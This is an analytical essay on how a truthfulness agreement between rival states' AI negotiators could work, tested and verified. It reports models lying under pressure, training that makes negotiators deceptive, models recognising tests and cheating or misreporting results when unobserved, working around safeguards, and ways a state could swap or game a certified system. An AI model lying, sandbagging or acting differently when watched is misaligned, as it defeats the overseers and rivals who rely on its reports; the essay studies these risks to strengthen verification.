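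Governments must decide whether to give a negotiating system the state's military secrets. A system that knows them might reveal them under skilful questioning or to a hacker, but one that doesn't might break the agreement by accidentally saying something false. A system without the secrets could avoid both problems by stating the limits of its knowledge, for instance that it can't see the records of missile deployments. But a cautious government might then keep its system ignorant of everything important. An agreement could prevent this by listing a few subjects on which each side must keep its system informed, such as whether reservists have received orders.

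### Permitted refusals

A right to silence protects a secret only if the system refuses consistently, including when the true answer would be harmless. The United States Navy has long followed such a policy by neither confirming nor denying that a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. In 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the ship was carrying any. It probably wasn't, but an exception for harmless cases would have made every later refusal evidence that a ship was carrying them.

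As in the earlier example of a state about to pull ahead, what a rival infers from silence depends on how many states with nothing to hide also stay silent.

### Deception in wartime

The law of war allows a good deal of lying. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by abusing their trust in the law's protection, as when soldiers pretend to surrender. States that signed a truthfulness agreement with no exception for ruses would therefore give up a lawful tactic, and their military staffs would object.

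An exception to the rule for military operations in general would also cover preparations for a surprise attack, and a false denial of such an attack is among the lies most worth preventing. An exception that applied only once fighting had begun would avoid this problem. The two sides would still need some way to believe each other to arrange a ceasefire, so it would make sense to keep at least one channel under the rule throughout a war.

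Evans and colleagues suggest that any system allowed to lie in some circumstances should be truthful about what those circumstances are. Applied to states, this would require each government to declare which of its systems were exempt and when.

### Binding only marked statements

An agreement could instead cover only statements that a government has deliberately marked. The idea comes from proposals about how AI companies deal with their own models. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that because companies routinely lie to their models in tests, a model has little reason to believe a genuine offer. It proposes an "honesty string", a fixed piece of text that a company would use only when telling the truth. The company could still run deceptive tests without the string.

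*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out a detailed policy that a company could adopt. The company would promise not to intentionally lie to or otherwise deceive a model in any statement between a pair of honesty tags. There are two exceptions. False statements may appear between tags in the data a model first learns from, so that it can read realistic discussions of the policy. The company may also test some models with false tagged statements, provided it has trained those models not to trust the tags.

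Most of the draft aims to keep the tags rare and hard to misuse. Only designated administrators could authorise them. The company would filter them out of other people's messages, train its models to recognise near copies, and promise never to mislead a model about which tags were real. It would also log every known use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter. The draft also protects whistleblowers.

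States would have to adapt this, because the draft covers what a company tells its own models. Diplomatic systems would mark messages to another government, preferably with a digital signature, since anyone can copy a piece of text. *Being honest with AIs* favours plain text partly because its author knows of no way for a language model to check a cryptographic key without outside tools, but diplomatic systems could have such tools. Each government would name the officials who could authorise a mark, and both would keep a log.

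If the agreement covered only marked statements, drafters would not have to define propaganda, ruses and ordinary bluffing to exclude them, and adjudicators would have far fewer statements to consider. The effects in a crisis should be much the same as with a right to silence. In the earlier example, a resolute state would mark its warning, while an irresolute one could still bluff without a mark, and its rival would ignore the bluff.

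But under Forethought's policy, a missing tag is not supposed to be significant evidence of deception in normal circumstances. A government in a crisis would find that hard to accept. It would ask the other side to tag its last message, and would suspect deception if the other side refused.

Forethought's test also depends on intention. Applied to states, it would usefully cover a government that deliberately keeps its system misinformed, as well as one that misleads with true statements. However, adjudicators would have to prove what officials intended, which is usually harder than showing that their records contradicted the statement.

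### Who decides what is true

Evans and colleagues warn that politicians may appoint evaluators who share their views. If later rulings rely on precedent, or on AI systems that the same evaluators approved, an early bias could last a long time. Whoever controls certification could also demand systems with approved opinions.

Two rival governments would watch each other's appointments to the panel closely, so capture by one side might be harder than in domestic politics. Deadlock would be more likely, because if each side appointed half the members, most serious accusations would probably end in a tie. Neutral members could break ties, but a great power can pressure small neutral countries.

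Evans and colleagues suggest, as one safeguard, allowing a system to express almost any opinion if it adds suitable caveats. Negotiators would need this because many territorial disputes depend on history and law. A system could say that its government considers a disputed island its own, which is true whoever owns it. Drafters should confine this freedom to questions of history and law, because otherwise a system could use the same wording for plain matters of fact, such as reporting that its government considers a base to hold 40 missiles.

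They also want judges to rely more on evidence than on precedent, and to reopen a ruling when new evidence appears. This suits disputes between states, where the best evidence often arrives years later.

Their suggestion of several separate evaluation bodies is less straightforward, and they point out themselves that it creates more bodies for someone to capture. Suppose each body has a 20 percent chance of falling under one side's influence, independently of the others. With a single body, the risk of a captured verdict is 20 percent. With three bodies, any one of which can condemn a statement, the risk that at least one is captured is:

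1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent

If a verdict needs two of the three, the risk that one side controls it falls to about 10 percent. Having several bodies therefore helps only if they decide by joint vote. The calculation assumes that pressure on one body doesn't affect the others, which is optimistic when the same government is pressuring them all.

Evans and colleagues also mention decentralised judges, modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on what will turn out to be true. These are harder to capture because many scattered people take part, but they would be of limited use here because the participants could not see secret records.

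### Truthfulness rules already in force

Several existing rules call for AI systems to be truthful or accurate. They mostly protect a system's own users, and none of them obliges a government's systems to tell a rival the truth.

Donald Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, ideological neutrality and truth-seeking. Truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order left exceptions for national security systems to later guidance.

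The White House budget director issued that guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. American law counts systems that handle information classified for reasons of foreign policy as national security systems, so a serious negotiating system would almost certainly be exempt. The guidance does cover other language models that the military departments buy. It lapses in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for putting the guidance into its contracts.

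Vought's procedure resembles a light form of certification. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including test scores for honesty and accuracy, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. An agency might accept self-evaluation from a supplier it can dismiss, but a state would have no reason to accept it from a rival.

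The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 rejected models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts" (Department of War, 2026). It gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, also made "objectively truthful" part of the department's definition of responsible AI.

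The users this strategy protects are American personnel. The same paragraph of the strategy calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and deceiving an enemy is often lawful. A model could therefore meet both demands by giving an American officer accurate information and writing false messages to the enemy.

China's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover systems that a ministry or the armed forces use internally.

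Two American companies have written honesty into the documents that guide their models. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not, by default, mislead users, including by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. These provisions would give a rival's envoy some protection if a foreign ministry used such a model to negotiate, but less if the ministry asked the model to draft a deceptive cable. Anthropic's honesty principles concern what Claude itself asserts, so the company's other rules would determine whether Claude drafted the cable.

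| Rule | Who benefits from the truth | Military or diplomatic use |
|---|---|---|
| US order and Vought's guidance | Users in federal agencies | National security systems exempt, though agencies may apply it |
| Department of War strategy | US military users | Applies to military models, with no duty to adversaries |
| China's interim measures | Members of the public in mainland China | Internal government use falls outside |
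| Anthropic's constitution | Anyone Claude talks to | Written for general-access models; specialised ones may differ |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Mainly users | A company policy, which binds no government |

The government rules also show how a state could write its own politics into a standard of truth. Trump's order contrasts truth with diversity, equity and inclusion, which it describes as an existential threat to reliable AI. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, objects that companies will have to satisfy each agency's own definition of truth-seeking, and expects this to promote censorship. China's measures combine accuracy with a duty to uphold core socialist values. Neither government is likely to accept the other's domestic standard as neutral. They would be more likely to agree on a shared rule if it covered only a short list of military facts and decisions.

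### A sample clause

A clause along these lines would combine the more workable options:

1. A listed AI system will not make a marked statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, if a competent AI system with access to its government's records could have recognised this.
2. Marked statements may concern military forces, orders, decisions already taken, and the probability of future action.
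3. A listed system may decline any question. But if it has made a marked statement, it must say on request whether the panel would find that statement misleading.
4. Each government answers for information that it falsified or withheld from its system.
5. Either government may refer a marked statement to a panel of three. Two votes decide the case, and new evidence can reopen it.
6. These duties continue in wartime. The clause does not restrict unmarked statements.

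A state could comply with the clause by never marking a statement as covered by it. The clause would then do little harm, but it would not prevent any wars. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to exchange marked statements on a few routine subjects every month. The exchanges would give their systems some practice and make a marked message in a crisis look less unusual.

The clause is also weakest on statements about resolve. It allows a marked statement that the government will probably fight, but the panel would have to check that probability against the government's records. A leader who intended to back down could tell the cabinet the opposite, and the records would match the bluff. The system would then pass on the bluff as a marked statement, and the rival would be more likely to believe it than if there were no agreement.

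The panel can apply the first and fourth points properly only if it sees secret records. Governments might show them to a few vetted outsiders after a dispute had ended, but probably not during one. Until then, the panel would depend on whatever evidence the accuser could bring. A country with good satellites and spies could catch many of its rival's false statements. A country without them would have to take most of what it heard on trust, and might reasonably refuse to sign unless the stronger side agreed to share some of its intelligence.

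## Testing whether an AI system keeps to the rule

An examiner can put a diplomatic AI system through the same crisis a thousand times, changing one detail each time, which is impossible with a human ambassador. Researchers have three main ways to test whether a system lies for its principal. They compare its answers under pressure with its answers when nothing is at stake, have it bargain over facts the researchers already know, or look for signs of lying in its internal activity.

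### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

Suppose a system's records show that a border brigade has ammunition for two days. An examiner first asks the system, with nothing at stake, how long the brigade could fight. The examiner then stages a negotiation in which the foreign ministry tells the system that the rival will demand less if it thinks the brigade is well supplied. If the system says two days the first time and three weeks the second, it has lied.

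*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind, built from 1,500 examples written by people. Each example concerns a definite fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. The researchers give the model a reason to misstate the fact, then ask about it three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check whether the model's belief is consistent. A second language model identifies the answer in each reply, and a program compares the answers. A reply given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says without pressure. A mistake that the model makes in both conditions doesn't count as a lie, and neither does an evasive reply.

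A test that ignores evasions suits an agreement that permits silence, but a model can score well on it by saying little. No model that Ren and colleagues reported on was openly honest in more than 46 percent of examples. The models' lie rates ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more factual knowledge but did not lie less.

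Scores have since improved greatly. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 95.4 percent on MASK in 2026, compared with 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. But newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. A foreign ministry could easily describe a bluff as harmless, or even as the best way to avoid a war.

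Automated scoring is a problem when lies are rare. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automated verdicts matched their labels 86.4 percent of the time. If an automated judge were still wrong in about 14 percent of cases, its errors could outnumber the lies of a model that lied in 5 percent of them. People would have to check any verdict that decided whether a system passed.

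MASK measures honesty rather than the truthfulness that the agreement would require. One of its six categories resembles the brigade example. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes this category as one in which the model is privately given specific facts and encouraged to tell the user a false story. An examiner who wrote the records can compare the system's statements with them directly.

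### Bargaining over secrets the examiner knows

A negotiator also chooses what to bring up, which a test of single questions can't show. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries such as rice and canned tuna. The buyer's maximum price was always higher than the seller's minimum, so a deal was always possible. In every round, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the bid reached the asking price, they traded at the midpoint. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing. In some games one side knew the other's limit, and in others neither did.

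The researchers had set both limits, so the judge, GPT-5.2, could compare every message with the truth. It rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 1.11 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.23, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each averaged about 1.36.

A rule against falsehoods would still permit much of the behaviour behind these averages. GPT-5.2 rated the models as rarely lying outright. One seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price, which is misleading but hard to call false. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller, however, would have broken the rule when it named a minimum about a dollar above its real one.

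Judges from different companies also drew the line between scores of 0 and 1 in different places. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order as GPT-5.2 but found more outright lies. That line matters most for a truthfulness agreement, so two governments using different judges could disagree about whether the same system had passed. They would need to agree in advance on a judge and on how to score some borderline examples.

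The models gained nothing from deception. When only the seller knew both limits, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer still took about 70 percent of the gains from trade. Players who knew only their own limit opened with tough offers, often beyond what the other side could accept, and players who knew both limits gave way.

Training made deception more profitable. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for the share of the gains it won. After training as a buyer, it pushed prices down by about 45 percent of the available gains, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35 points. After training as a seller, it pushed prices up by 35 or 47 percent of the gains, depending on the training method, and its rating fell by up to 0.72 points. With one method, the average price exceeded the buyer's maximum, so the buyer lost money. The results were similar for more expensive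 goods.

In a further test, the researchers blocked the messages and left only the prices. The trained buyer's advantage almost vanished, so it had been winning through what it said. The trained seller still got high prices but closed far fewer deals, which suggests that it relied more on aggressive offers.

A foreign ministry that trained a negotiator to win better settlements might therefore unintentionally make it more deceptive. The evidence comes from one small model that could not reason before answering, and only one person, an author of the paper, checked the judge's ratings by hand, on 20 conversations. I would still expect larger models to face similar pressure, because the same training would reward them for misleading too. An examiner could repeat the experiment, replacing the groceries with a disputed island and the price limits with secret costs of war.

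### Detectors that look inside the model

In a real crisis, the rival doesn't know the facts it is asking about, so a detector that could recognise lying without checking answers against the facts would be much more useful. Most candidates are probes, which use the long lists of numbers, called activations, that a language model produces as it works. Researchers record activations while the model tells the truth and while it lies, then fit a simple formula that tells the two apart.

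In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They first told 31 models to lie about trivia the models knew. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to hide something, for example that they were deliberately doing badly at maths. Each score below is the average of the share of lies a detector caught and the share of honest answers it judged honest, so guessing would score 50 percent.

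| What the detector uses | Lying on instruction | Lying after training |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Activations when the model then answers "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Answers to 50 unrelated follow-up questions | 85% | 50% |

The fourth detector was another language model that read the reasoning the tested model had written before answering. It scored 82 percent on the trained models. That figure overstates the detector's performance, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This detector also depends on models continuing to reason openly. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

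False alarms would be a problem even if a detector kept working. According to its developers, an earlier probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in its calibration, and correcting it lowered the catch rate to 73 percent. If one diplomatic statement in 1,000 were a lie, a probe with the corrected rate would flag 73 of the 100 lies in 100,000 statements, along with 999 honest statements. About 93 percent of the flagged statements would be honest, so a flag could justify a closer look at a statement but not an accusation.

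A probe can work across situations only if something similar happens inside the model whenever it lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats whether this happens as an open question, and there are reasons to doubt it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail when researchers move them from one type of lie to another, especially when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie. For that reason, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes probes trained on lies told under instruction and tests them on other kinds, such as a model's false claims about itself. Role-play also causes difficulty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who assert false things, which is close to what a negotiator does.

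The kind of deception a probe detects also matters for a treaty. *AgentDecept* (2026) defines separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Under most versions of the agreement, only falsification would be a breach. A probe that reacted to all three would also flag systems that were only exercising their right to silence.

All these experiments have to establish what a model believes, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. A model trained to say that a base is empty may have come to believe it, in which case it isn't lying and there is no lie to detect.

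One way to check whether a system is lying is to give it a task that would reveal what it believes. Researchers trained some language models to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing it. When asked directly, such a model answered that it had no information about the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French, it used the feminine form. On tasks like this, the newer of the two models they used revealed the hidden belief 78 percent of the time. An examiner could likewise ask a diplomatic system to plan fuel deliveries for the army, and see whether the plan supplied a base that the system had called empty.

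Models that governments have already shaped may be a better test of lie-detection methods than any model built for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using Chinese models for such tests and trains truthfulness probes on several of them.

### When a model knows it is a test

An AI system might keep to the rule only when it is being tested, much as car makers have built engines that ran cleanly only in the laboratory. This could happen without its government intending it, because newer models are good at detecting tests.

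In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of some extreme scenarios it had used to test Claude Haiku 4.5, including blackmail and attempted murder. The company said the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real extreme situations (quoted in Willison 2025). By June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had so far changed the model's behaviour only modestly.

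Awareness of being tested may be influencing models' choices more often. Anthropic scored 43 percent of conversations from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 as showing that this awareness had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In it, cheema complains that the company gave little idea of how the model's behaviour had changed, or in which direction.

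In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an added line saying that the task measured their behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. It made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier (57 percent and 53 percent). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 looked almost perfectly honest at first, but closer inspection showed that it had misreported some of the numbers in its own code.

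Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 lied and colluded with competitors, and its reasoning described the customers as only part of a simulation. It might behave better with real people. But *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model refused to commit insurance fraud, and speculates that its limits depend on how easy an act is to detect. If so, the model would be most willing to lie about a state's resolve, which is the hardest thing for a rival to check.

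A government can also change a system's behaviour after certification by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model. Mythos 5.1, for example, is willing to assert low-harm falsehoods on request, so whether it does so can depend on its instructions. Examiners would have to certify the instructions together with the model and test the model with others that a government under pressure might write. They would still need proof that the state kept using the model and instructions they had examined.

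### One lie in a thousand

Suppose a system lies at random in one statement out of every 1,000. The chance that it gets through a test of 100 questions without lying is:

0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905

Suppose an AI system lies at random in one out of every 1,000 answers. It will pass a test of 100 questions about 90 percent of the time. To cut that to 5 percent, the examiner would need to ask about 3,000 questions and recognise every lie. That is a lot of work for people but not for an automated test.

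A government that wanted to cheat would want a system that told the truth about troop numbers for years and then lied once, when a rival asked whether the government would fight. Testers who asked only routine questions would miss such a lie, however many they asked. Claude came close to this pattern in Payne's nuclear games, where its actions matched its signals in minor disputes but often went further than its signals in serious ones.

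The examiner can stage crises instead. Suppose the system would lie in every real crisis, but recognises a staged one 99 percent of the time and then tells the truth. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of passing 100 staged crises is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. But if every scenario has the same giveaway, such as an invented country, the system will pass them all.

Developers know about the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in every setting. Anthropic tests whether its models can deliberately limit an action to very rare occasions, as a model that lied only rarely would need to do.

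### Unannounced tests and training records

A rival state could test the system when it has no reason to expect a test. In ordinary diplomatic exchanges, the rival could include questions whose answers it already knows from satellites or spies. These would look like any other questions because the rival's real diplomats would be asking them. At ten a week, 3,000 questions would take almost six years. The rival could ask more in a crisis, for example about reservists it had already seen reporting for duty. But a government that knew roughly what its rival could see would lie only about other things.

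Examiners can also make staged tests harder to recognise. Ren and colleagues avoided stock names such as "ABC Company" for this reason, and Scale AI keeps 500 of the MASK examples private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Recordings of real negotiations would be more convincing. The examiner would replay one up to a difficult question and let the system answer afresh. Anthropic has used a similar method with transcripts from its coding tool to measure how often a model took destructive actions. The examiner could then repeat each test, this time telling the system that it is a test, as peralice did. A system that became more truthful when told should fail, even if its other answers were good.

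Monitoring an AI system in use can reveal behaviour that is too rare for earlier tests to catch. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards or overstating what a user had authorised in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored. If such behaviour occurred in one of every 10,000 completions, a 100-question test would have a 99 percent chance of missing it. States could search the logs of their diplomatic systems in the same way, but they would find a lie told during a crisis only after the system had told it.

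Examining a government's training records avoids some of these difficulties, because the records do not depend on whether the system detected a test. Anthropic already reviews its training for lying and cheating, and for signs that a model was reasoning about how a grader would score it. A treaty examiner could search for practice crises in which a successful bluff was rewarded. That search would not be enough, because in the grocery experiment, rewarding the model only for good deals made it less honest. The examiner would also need to see what the training rewarded, and to be sure that the government had handed over all the records.

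The tests don't have to be perfect. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state's system would lie in a crisis, and the examination catches 20 percent of such systems. After a pass, the chance is still:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26 percent

In the earlier bargaining example, where 60 of every 100 receivers were irresolute, about 15 of those 60 could then bluff successfully. The demander would tolerate up to 40 bluffers, so it would believe a claim of resolve, as it would without a test. Where 90 of every 100 were irresolute, about 23 could bluff successfully and the demander would tolerate only 10, so it would not believe the claim. The examination would have to catch about 71 percent of the systems built to lie in a crisis before a pass would persuade the demander in that case.

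Nobody knows whether any current method can do that, because researchers have no real examples to practise on. Cooney and colleagues recommend contests in which one team trains models to get past the detectors and another tries to catch them. Two governments could hold such a contest before signing anything. Each would submit a mixture of truthful systems and systems trained to lie in a crisis, then learn how many of its lying systems the other's examiners caught.

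## Verifying that the tested system is the one the state uses

Suppose a foreign ministry submits a truthful AI system for examination, and the system passes every test. On the first day of a crisis, the ministry switches to a system that bluffs. The new messages arrive over the same line and in the same style, so the rival state can't tell that the system has changed.

Customers of AI companies already face a mild form of this problem. *One Token Is Enough* (Gao et al., 2026) checked 31 commercial services that claimed to run Llama models and found that the output of 11 did not statistically match that of the genuine models. Sellers have a motive to substitute a smaller or compressed model because it costs less to run. The paper proposes a cheap check, which is to ask an everyday question many times and compare the spread of very short answers with the genuine model's. This might expose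 a seller who was cutting costs, but a government could afford to run both the tested system and a lying one, and use the lying one only for questions about the dispute.

### Proving which software is running

Remote attestation is a way to prove to someone far away which software a computer is running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's own operating system cannot read or alter. Apple's phones have a similar area for fingerprints and other biometric data. For a diplomatic system, attestation would work roughly like this:

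1. During certification, examiners compute a hash of the approved software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one word of the file produces a different code.
2. When the ministry starts the system, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The rival checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

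The hash can cover the system's written instructions as well as the model, so the ministry couldn't rewrite them without detection after certification. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes software that compares an AI agent's model, tools and instructions with the approved versions before the agent runs, and blocks the agent from starting if any differ. So far this software exists only in a simulation.

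The rival also has to trust the signature. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that attestation offers no protection against an operator who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. A government that could make its own chips, or obtain the secret keys from a manufacturer, could sign any hash it liked. Neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust the other's chips in the other's ministries.

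Even a chip from an honest manufacturer may not be secure enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a graduate student who broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020 using a laptop. It also cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies. A state trying to break a chip would have far more money than a student and would have the machine in its own building. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing deployed AI systems and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

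### Signed statements and sealed logs

If a truthfulness agreement covers only marked statements, as in the sample clause, each statement can carry a signature that the hardware produces only while the certified software is running. The rival would treat everything else as an ordinary diplomatic message. Examiners would then have to show only that a particular statement came from a particular system, which is much easier than searching a whole country for hidden computers that might run a lying AI system.

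Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate output, but mainly so that their own services can recognise it later. A treaty would need a certificate that links each answer to the question, the model and the hardware, and that an outsider could check. Ansari groups such certificates with technologies that need roughly five to ten years of research. Running models inside trusted execution environments is two or three years away, and Ansari thinks it depends more on companies' product decisions than on missing technology.

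A signature would not stop a ministry from asking the same question until it liked the answer. Suppose the certified system makes a false statement once in every 1,000 answers. If the ministry privately asks it 1,000 times whether the army is ready, the chance of getting at least one false answer is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 percent

The ministry could then send that answer with a valid signature. To prevent this, the hardware could number every answer, including those that the ministry never sends. If the numbers jumped from 12 to 1,012, the rival would know that something was wrong. Baker and colleagues think that secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, might also stop an operator from deleting or withholding such certificates. The ministry would need to draft and rehearse on another machine, because innocent work on this one would also leave gaps.

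The ministry could also keep an encrypted log of what the system read, what the rival asked and what the system answered. It would send the rival a hash of the log with each statement, so that it would be practically impossible to change the log later without detection. After the crisis, examiners could use the log to repeat the conversation. Language models choose their words partly at random, but a recorded number called a seed lets an examiner reproduce the choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how to run the same model with the same seed and count the places where the output differs. The method is meant to catch people smuggling a stolen model out of a data centre, but it would also reveal that a different model had written an answer. Examiners could repeat only a sample of the conversations at a large AI company, but a diplomatic system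 might make a few hundred marked statements in a crisis, few enough to repeat them all.

These checks would not catch false records. If officials invented a cabinet decision and gave it to the certified system, the hash, the signature and the repeated conversation would all match. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that trusted hardware will faithfully execute whatever code it receives, and an audit trail will faithfully record whatever an agent does. To catch false records, examiners would have to compare the system's briefing with the original files in the cabinet office and the defence ministry, and governments would have to accept a penalty if the two didn't match. The size of the penalty needed to deter false records depends on the chance of being caught.

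*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible now. But it cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the strictest audits, those designed to detect active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A government could also refuse an audit. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could then presume the state has broken the rules, as nuclear inspectors can. That would be harder to justify here, because an honest government also has good reasons to keep foreigners away from its cabinet papers.

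### Proposals for large data centres

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns the huge amounts of computing used to produce and run the most capable models. Baker and colleagues consider computing that uses thousands of AI chips over several months. They want a verifier to establish that a state has described its computing accurately, that the computing complies with the rules, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that no data centres are hidden. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all of this on its own. Among the rules they suggest such methods might check are norms of truthfulness for widely used models.

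A lying negotiator could be much smaller, running on a single server with eight chips, on a classified network in a ministry basement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden facilities is the first part of verification to fail. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 leading chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the same rate, eight chips would use 8 kilowatts, which a family home can draw.

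Signed statements make this search unnecessary, because it doesn't matter how many other systems a state has if the rival believes only the certified one. The six layers would still have to show that nobody had tampered with that system.

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness | Use for one classified server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A different model or different instructions | Partly on sale, but probably hackable | Good, if both sides trust the chip |
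| Network taps | Data that don't fit the declared work | Devices and analysis need development | Good, since a tap could record everything entering and leaving |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Unsolved technical problems | Poor, since a small system would be lost in measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an insider knows and reports | Could start soon | Weak, since few people need to know |
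| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Could start soon | Weak, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Anything spies or intercepted messages reveal | Already in use | Uncertain, but needs no cooperation |

Baker and colleagues expect only the security features and the network taps to have a chance of working for small deployments. Whistleblowing, for example, is less likely when fewer people are involved. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 percent. For 12 carefully chosen officials running the secret negotiator, the same assumption gives 11 percent. A single defector can still expose a programme, as Pasechnik did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, but a rival state can't rely on this happening.

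The small size also makes it easier to replace the chips with trustworthy ones. Baker and colleagues worry that making existing chips trustworthy could mean replacing millions of them. At their figure of $30,000 a chip, 4 million would cost $120 billion, but eight would cost $240,000. Even if a specially designed secure chip cost a hundred times as much, two governments could afford enough for their negotiating systems.

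Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, study three goals: locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs, and checking that the model a state submits for testing is the one it uses. The third is close to what a truthfulness agreement needs. They propose running the model in a trusted execution environment during the test and afterwards, and checking that the code and weights match. Like Baker and colleagues, they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

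They add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For a diplomatic system, examiners could seal the server after testing it, point cameras at it and return to inspect the seals. This would be much easier for one machine than for a data centre. The seals and cameras would show whether anyone had opened the server, but not whether the ministry was sending messages from another one, so the sealed server would still have to sign each message.

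Scher and Thiergart also suggest building AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. If AI systems did much of a ministry's technical work, their refusals could partly replace the objections that human insiders might have raised to the switch. But just a few willing people at the ministry could retrain the systems to stop refusing.

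### Hardware that both rivals help to build

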